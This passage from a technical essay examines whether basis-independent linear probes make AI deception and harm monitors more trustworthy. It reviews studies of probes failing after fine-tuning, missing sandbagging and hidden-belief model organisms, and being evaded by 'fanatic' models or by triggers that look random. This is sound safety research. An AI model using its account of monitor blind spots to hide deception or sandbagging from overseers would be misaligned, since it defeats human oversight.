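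Coverage also depends on an arbitrary choice of bank. Computing a probe's in-span fraction requires its weights, and anyone who has those could add the probe to the bank. This would raise the fraction to 1 without adding any evidence that the probe transfers.

A more direct check would be to run fresh, unlabelled text from the intended use through both models and compare the carried probe's scores with the original probe's. This requires access to the old model, but it works for any probe and doesn't depend on the basis, because it uses only scores. It would not detect a case like sycophancy, where the carried probe can reproduce the old scores while the new model behaves differently. The operator needs labels from the new model to detect that.

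## Whether basis independence makes harm and deception detectors more trustworthy

A carried probe can reproduce every one of its old scores and still miss something that the new model does. Basis independence is therefore not enough to make a monitor trustworthy, but there is an argument that it helps. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two models can produce the same outputs although their hidden states use different coordinates.
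2. What a model represents does not depend on the coordinates in which we write it down.
3. A detector that depends on the coordinates may therefore report an accident of the coordinate system as a fact about the model.
4. So a detector becomes more trustworthy when we remove the dependence.

### Same outputs, different coordinates

If the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm is rotated and the weights are changed to match, the outputs stay the same. This is enough for the first premise. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes a similar argument for any linear layer.

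One can object that equal outputs don't make two networks the same. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that such networks can respond differently when someone intervenes on their hidden states. In the toy network, the hidden state (3, 1) and the readout row (2, 1) give a logit of 7, and setting the state's first coordinate to zero lowers the logit to 1. In the rotated copy, the state (−1, 3) and the row (−1, 2) also give 7, but setting the state's first coordinate to zero lowers the logit only to 6.

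But these are two different interventions. The original's first coordinate is the copy's second, and setting that one to zero gives (−1)(−1) + 2·0 = 1, as before. The networks respond differently only when the intervention isn't translated into the new coordinates. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about steering. If a change of coordinates turns h into Ah, adding Av to the new state has the same effect as adding v to the old one.

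Two equivalent networks can also start to behave differently after further training, because Adam's updates depend on the choice of basis. This matters for predicting how a model will change, but not for a monitor, which only has to detect what the model is doing now.

### One fixed checkpoint

An engineer who runs a fixed probe on a fixed model has little reason to care about the second premise. Lee and Kondor reply that fixing the weights does not make their coordinates part of the represented information. But their reply concerns probes used to support coordinate-independent claims about a representation, and the engineer makes no such claim.

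The premise matters much more to an auditor. Suppose an auditor searches for signs of deception using probes that each read only one coordinate, finds nothing, and reports that the model does not represent its answers as false. The same search might succeed in a rotated copy of the model. The negative result would then reflect the limits of the search rather than what the model represents. A search over all linear probes avoids this problem, because rotating a linear probe gives another linear probe.

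### Artefacts in practice

Good evidence shows that coordinates can produce artefacts. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a method for judging from hidden states whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. To select the main directions of variation in the passage's hidden states, the method shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens and keeps only the leading directions that have more variance than the shuffled data. It then measures how much of the answer lies in those directions.

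Shuffling makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose all the hidden states lie on a line along the first axis. Shuffling only changes their order, so the variance stays the same and the line fails the comparison. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees, shuffling the two coordinates separately scatters the points into a square cloud with about half the line's variance in any direction, so the same line passes.

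Karasan applied five output-preserving rotations to each of five small models and used three sets of questions, which gave 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the number of directions changed for 79% of passages and the final decision changed for 26%. Repeating the random shuffling without a rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

Measurements based on gradients have a similar weakness. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a and then by b, so only the product ab matters. The gradient with respect to a is proportional to b. Replacing a with a/10 and b with 10b therefore leaves the output unchanged but makes this gradient ten times as large. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that if every component has its own free scale and a nonzero gradient, rescaling can produce any ranking of the components by gradient size. This result covers standard attention heads and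 the neurons of a common kind of gated MLP. A researcher who uses raw gradients to find the heads responsible for deception could therefore get different lists from two equivalent models.

An ordinary monitor is less vulnerable than either of these methods, because rotating or refitting a linear probe restores its scores after the activations are rotated. The third premise is therefore true, but it applies mainly to methods that treat individual coordinates or arbitrary scales as meaningful.

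### Stability without accuracy

In Karasan's tests, invariance made the measurement repeatable but not noticeably more accurate. Two scores that use only inner products changed by less than one part in ten million under the rotations, but they distinguished the two kinds of passage only about as well as the original method did.

An invariant detector can also carry a misleading cue from one model to another. Nyoma trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history, and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1, which means the probes perfectly separated lies from honest answers. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probes may have detected the game instead of the lie.

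Other models probably represent fiction games too, so a basis-free probe could transfer between model families by detecting the game instead of a shared representation of deception. Successful transfer makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one model's coordinates, but it does not rule out this shared confound. Changing the kind of lie, as Nyoma did in another test, is a better way to check for it.

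Invariance makes a monitor more trustworthy only to the extent that its failures come from dependence on the choice of coordinates. If a monitor fails in 10% of new situations and a fifth of those failures come from this dependence, perfect invariance reduces the failure rate only to 8%.

### How monitors fail after model updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when a model changes and its monitor does not. The study tested linear probes at six layers in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, detecting high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. None of the tasks involved detecting deception.

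Duan froze the probes, updated the models in up to twelve ways and scored the same test prompts again. This gave 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample. A large drop means AUROC fell by at least 0.05. In the table, LoRA is the low-compute fine-tuning method described earlier, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on a model already compressed to 4 bits.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
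|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The choice of cutoff does not explain the difference between quantization and fine-tuning. When Duan varied the cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. However, the cells are far from independent, because they come from two models and four datasets, and the results for merged adapters mostly repeat those for unmerged ones, with almost exactly the same cells failing.

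The probe's task affected the drops nearly as much as the update did. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for separating unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed what the personal-information probes measured. But fine-tuning on refusals did little damage to the probes for unsafe requests.

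Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, these figures would also stay the same if an update lowered every score equally and the monitor therefore stopped raising alarms.

An operator can partly predict which monitors will fail before testing them. Duan trained models to predict the change in AUROC from information such as the layer, the task and the geometry of the original hidden states. For types of update absent from the training data, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table.

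### Realigning a stale monitor

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells tested. The updated models still held the information, so it might be possible to repair the old probes without new labels. An operator would run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped states. A similar method transfers probes between model families, but the repair should be easier because the new model started out as the old one.

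Duan tested the repair on 216 cells. The probes still worked well enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. Only a map fitted to correctly paired hidden states helped, while incorrect pairs or a random rotation made the probes worse. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. That is a lenient standard, but recovery was often nearly complete. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best realigned versions reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

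Fine-tuning cannot have merely changed the basis by exactly rotating the whole residual stream, although Duan suggests that it can rotate internal coordinates. An exact rotation would have to rotate every token's starting vector, and LoRA adapters normally leave those vectors alone. The results with anchored probes after light fine-tuning also suggest that the stream barely rotates. A fitted map can do more than undo a rotation. For example, it can suppress a direction in which fine-tuning has added noise.

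These failures are therefore coordinate failures only in the loose sense that the information survived but the old probe no longer read it correctly. No theorem about output-preserving changes guarantees that an invariant monitor would have kept working. Measuring how the hidden states had moved and correcting for it did work. Duan recommends checking monitors after every fine-tuning run and trying realignment before collecting new labels. That seems sensible, although the evidence comes from two fairly small models.

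### Failures that remain in every basis

Realignment works because the inputs and the meaning of the labels stay the same while the model changes. Many failures happen the other way round, with a fixed model and a new situation. If training is equivariant, a probe's scores on the new inputs are then the same in every coordinate system, and so is its failure. It helps to distinguish four kinds of failure:

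| Kind | What goes wrong | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The probe reads surviving information in the wrong way | Realigning the hidden states restores the scores |
| Data | The training examples differ from the monitored inputs | Examples from the new situation help, but refitting on the old ones does not |
| Labels | The labels do not mark the property that the operator cares about | The examples themselves turn out to be doubtful |
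| Causation | The probe reads something that accompanies the behaviour without producing it | Removing it leaves the behaviour unchanged |

One monitor can suffer from several of these at once.

### Deception probes in new situations

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an influential set of linear probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. It trained the probes on simple factual statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. The paper reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

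Cooney and colleagues then tried Apollo's method on harder cases. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can test detectors on them. Each model hid something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of underperforming in mathematics. The probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the original models when they were prompted to lie, but only 0.52 on the model organisms.

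Coordinates cannot explain this drop, because Cooney and colleagues fitted a new probe to every model organism. Fine-tuning was not the main cause either, because Apollo's probes were still near chance when they prompted the original models to hide the user's gender. The probes apparently failed because the examples of deception in their training data were too different from this kind.

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a threshold with 1% false alarms. The scores still separated lies from honest answers to some extent, but not well enough for a reliable alarm.

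A second kind of probe did better, using the model's hidden state as it answered the question "did you lie?". It scored 0.85 on the prompted secrets about gender, but its median across all the model organisms was 0.65. Fine-tuning may have caused the drop, but these probes were also trained anew for each model, so a simple change of basis cannot explain it.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found a similar gap on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Small neural probes trained on instructed lies averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other types. On one type, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, Llama's probe scored 0.49. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data often made the probes worse on new types, even as they kept improving on instructed lies.

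For that type of lie, the probes' AUROC was highest when they could use only the text and a summary of the model's output probabilities, and it fell slightly when they could also read hidden states. This is probably because the summary had only eight numbers, which gave the probes fewer details of the training lies to learn. Output probabilities are also basis-independent, since they do not depend on internal coordinates, but that probably does not explain the result.

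A probe can fail even when the hidden states contain the right information in an accessible form. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. In the first two, the model acts as a trader who may hide insider trading. In the third, the model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606.

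Yoo and Skapars reduced the hidden states to the 100 directions in which the training data varied most. Probes trained on the new datasets within these directions scored 0.869 on sandbagging and at least 0.936 on the other two datasets. These directions therefore contained the information needed for detection, but the probes trained on role-play had weighted the wrong directions.

They then looked for a subset of the 100 directions that would transfer. Using labels from the new datasets to choose 8 to 15 directions, they raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, although the probe's weights were still learned from role-play data. They also tried selecting directions without those labels, by asking a language model to describe each direction from its most extreme examples and judge whether it would generalize. The 19 directions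 it rated highest gave AUROCs of 0.881 on trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, which are 78% and 25% of the improvement achieved with labels.

This method repairs data failures by removing directions that the training data made misleading. It depends on the basis, because Yoo and Skapars scale every coordinate to equal variance before they compute the 100 directions, and a rotation before that step would generally lead to different directions. A safety team may reasonably accept this dependence on a fixed model if the probe becomes more accurate.

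### Doubtful labels

A deception detector needs examples of deception, and it is often unclear whether an example qualifies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give three reasons for doubt:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice misleads Alice, but perhaps only in the way that a stick insect misleads predators.
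- The model may be playing a role. If a prompt asks it to act as a liar, it may be following the instruction without trying to make anyone believe something false.
- The prompt may change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is sincere.

One proposed way to tell strategy from reflex is to change the scenario and check whether the behaviour changes too. A poker player, for example, bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent could see the cards.

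Fine-tuned models raise the same doubts. A model that learns to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. For their own model organisms, they kept only answers where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested the belief indirectly, such as by asking for a French translation in which the word endings depend on the speaker's gender. In these tests, the models acted on their supposed belief about the user's gender in 60% to 78% of cases.

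This procedure is somewhat circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because proving that a model's output differs from its beliefs is already a form of lie detection. It also favours detectors that read the model's reasoning, one of which had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

How much damage can bad labels do? Suppose a fraction α of the supposed lies are sincere. A perfect lie detector would leave those unflagged, so it would catch a share 1 − α of the supposed lies and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be

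½(1 − α) + ½ = 1 − α/2

If 30% of the statements labelled as lies were sincere, a perfect detector would appear to score 0.85. For it to score 0.52, 96% would have to be sincere, so bad labels alone probably don't explain why Apollo's probes failed on the model organisms. They could explain more of the loss in Goyal and colleagues' tests, since Cooney and colleagues found noisy labels among the lies told under pressure. Labels can also describe the wrong model, as they did when a sycophancy probe was applied to a second model that gave in to users on different prompts.

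### Liars and fanatics

Some labels are accurate but mark the wrong property. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two models that behaved almost identically on a toy task, giving hostile replies to one kind of question. The "liar" had learned only the hostile replies, while the "fanatic" had also learned to treat the hostility as helpful. In the main tests, deception probes flagged the liar 96% to 100% of the time and the fanatic 0% to 21%.

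Haralambiev concludes that these probes detect inner conflict, not bad values. That is plausible, and if it is correct, the problem is in the labels. They mark whether a model acts against its own view of what is right, but the operator wants to know whether its actions are harmful. Rotating the hidden states would not make the labels distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

The experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. It used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the fanatic 21% of the time and the unmodified model 33% of the time. In other layers, it flagged the fanatic 60% to 67% of the time. The results also changed with the wording of the text the model had just processed, so belief may not fully explain them. Because both models were openly hostile, a text monitor could have caught either of them.

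Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour are indistinguishable from a random selection. The experiment does not show that the fanatic's triggers were this complex. More generally, invariance to coordinates does not protect a monitor against a model or user working against it.

### Prediction without causation

Suppose one coordinate controls whether a model lies and another records whether the prompt proposes a game. If the model lies in every game in the training data and nowhere else, both coordinates detect the lies perfectly. Setting the first coordinate to its honest value stops the lies, but changing the second has no effect. If the model later lies outside a game, only a probe on the first coordinate will detect the lie.

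Researchers therefore test a probe direction by adding it to the hidden state or removing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Nyoma added a deception direction to honest answers and got incoherent text instead of lies in all eight trials. Subtracting the direction from lies did not restore the truth in any of eight trials. The direction may accompany deception without causing it. However, eight trials are few, and adding a large enough vector in almost any direction could make a model incoherent.

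*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has a related limit. The study asked two models whether statements were true and sometimes instructed them to answer incorrectly. Linear probes could predict the model's answer, "True" or "False", under every kind of instruction. Long and colleagues suggest that the models still represent the facts and reverse only the choice of word in later layers, but they note that probe results cannot prove this. They also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so each probe could have succeeded by detecting either the truth of the statement or the planned answer.

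A monitor can use a direction that does not cause the behaviour it detects. A thermometer detects a fever without causing it, and a probe can be useful as long as its correlation with the behaviour holds. A failed causal test mainly means that the correlation may break in a new situation. Changing the basis does not make a correlated direction causal.

Causal tests do need basis independence themselves. To remove what a probe w reads, we have to choose a vector v to subtract:

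h_new = h − (w·h / w·v) v

The usual choice is v = w. With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this gives (1, −1). If the first axis is stretched tenfold, the state becomes (30, 1) and the equivalent probe becomes (0.1, 1). Setting v equal to the new probe gives about (29.6, −2.96), which is (2.96, −2.96) in the old coordinates. The probe's output is zero in both cases, but the two interventions leave the network in different states and could affect its behaviour differently.

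If we instead treat v as a vector and stretch it to (10, 1), the result is (10, −1), which is (1, −1) in the old coordinates, as it should be. As with mean-difference probes, the danger is greatest inside attention heads, where a researcher who ignores the difference could draw opposite causal conclusions from two equivalent models.
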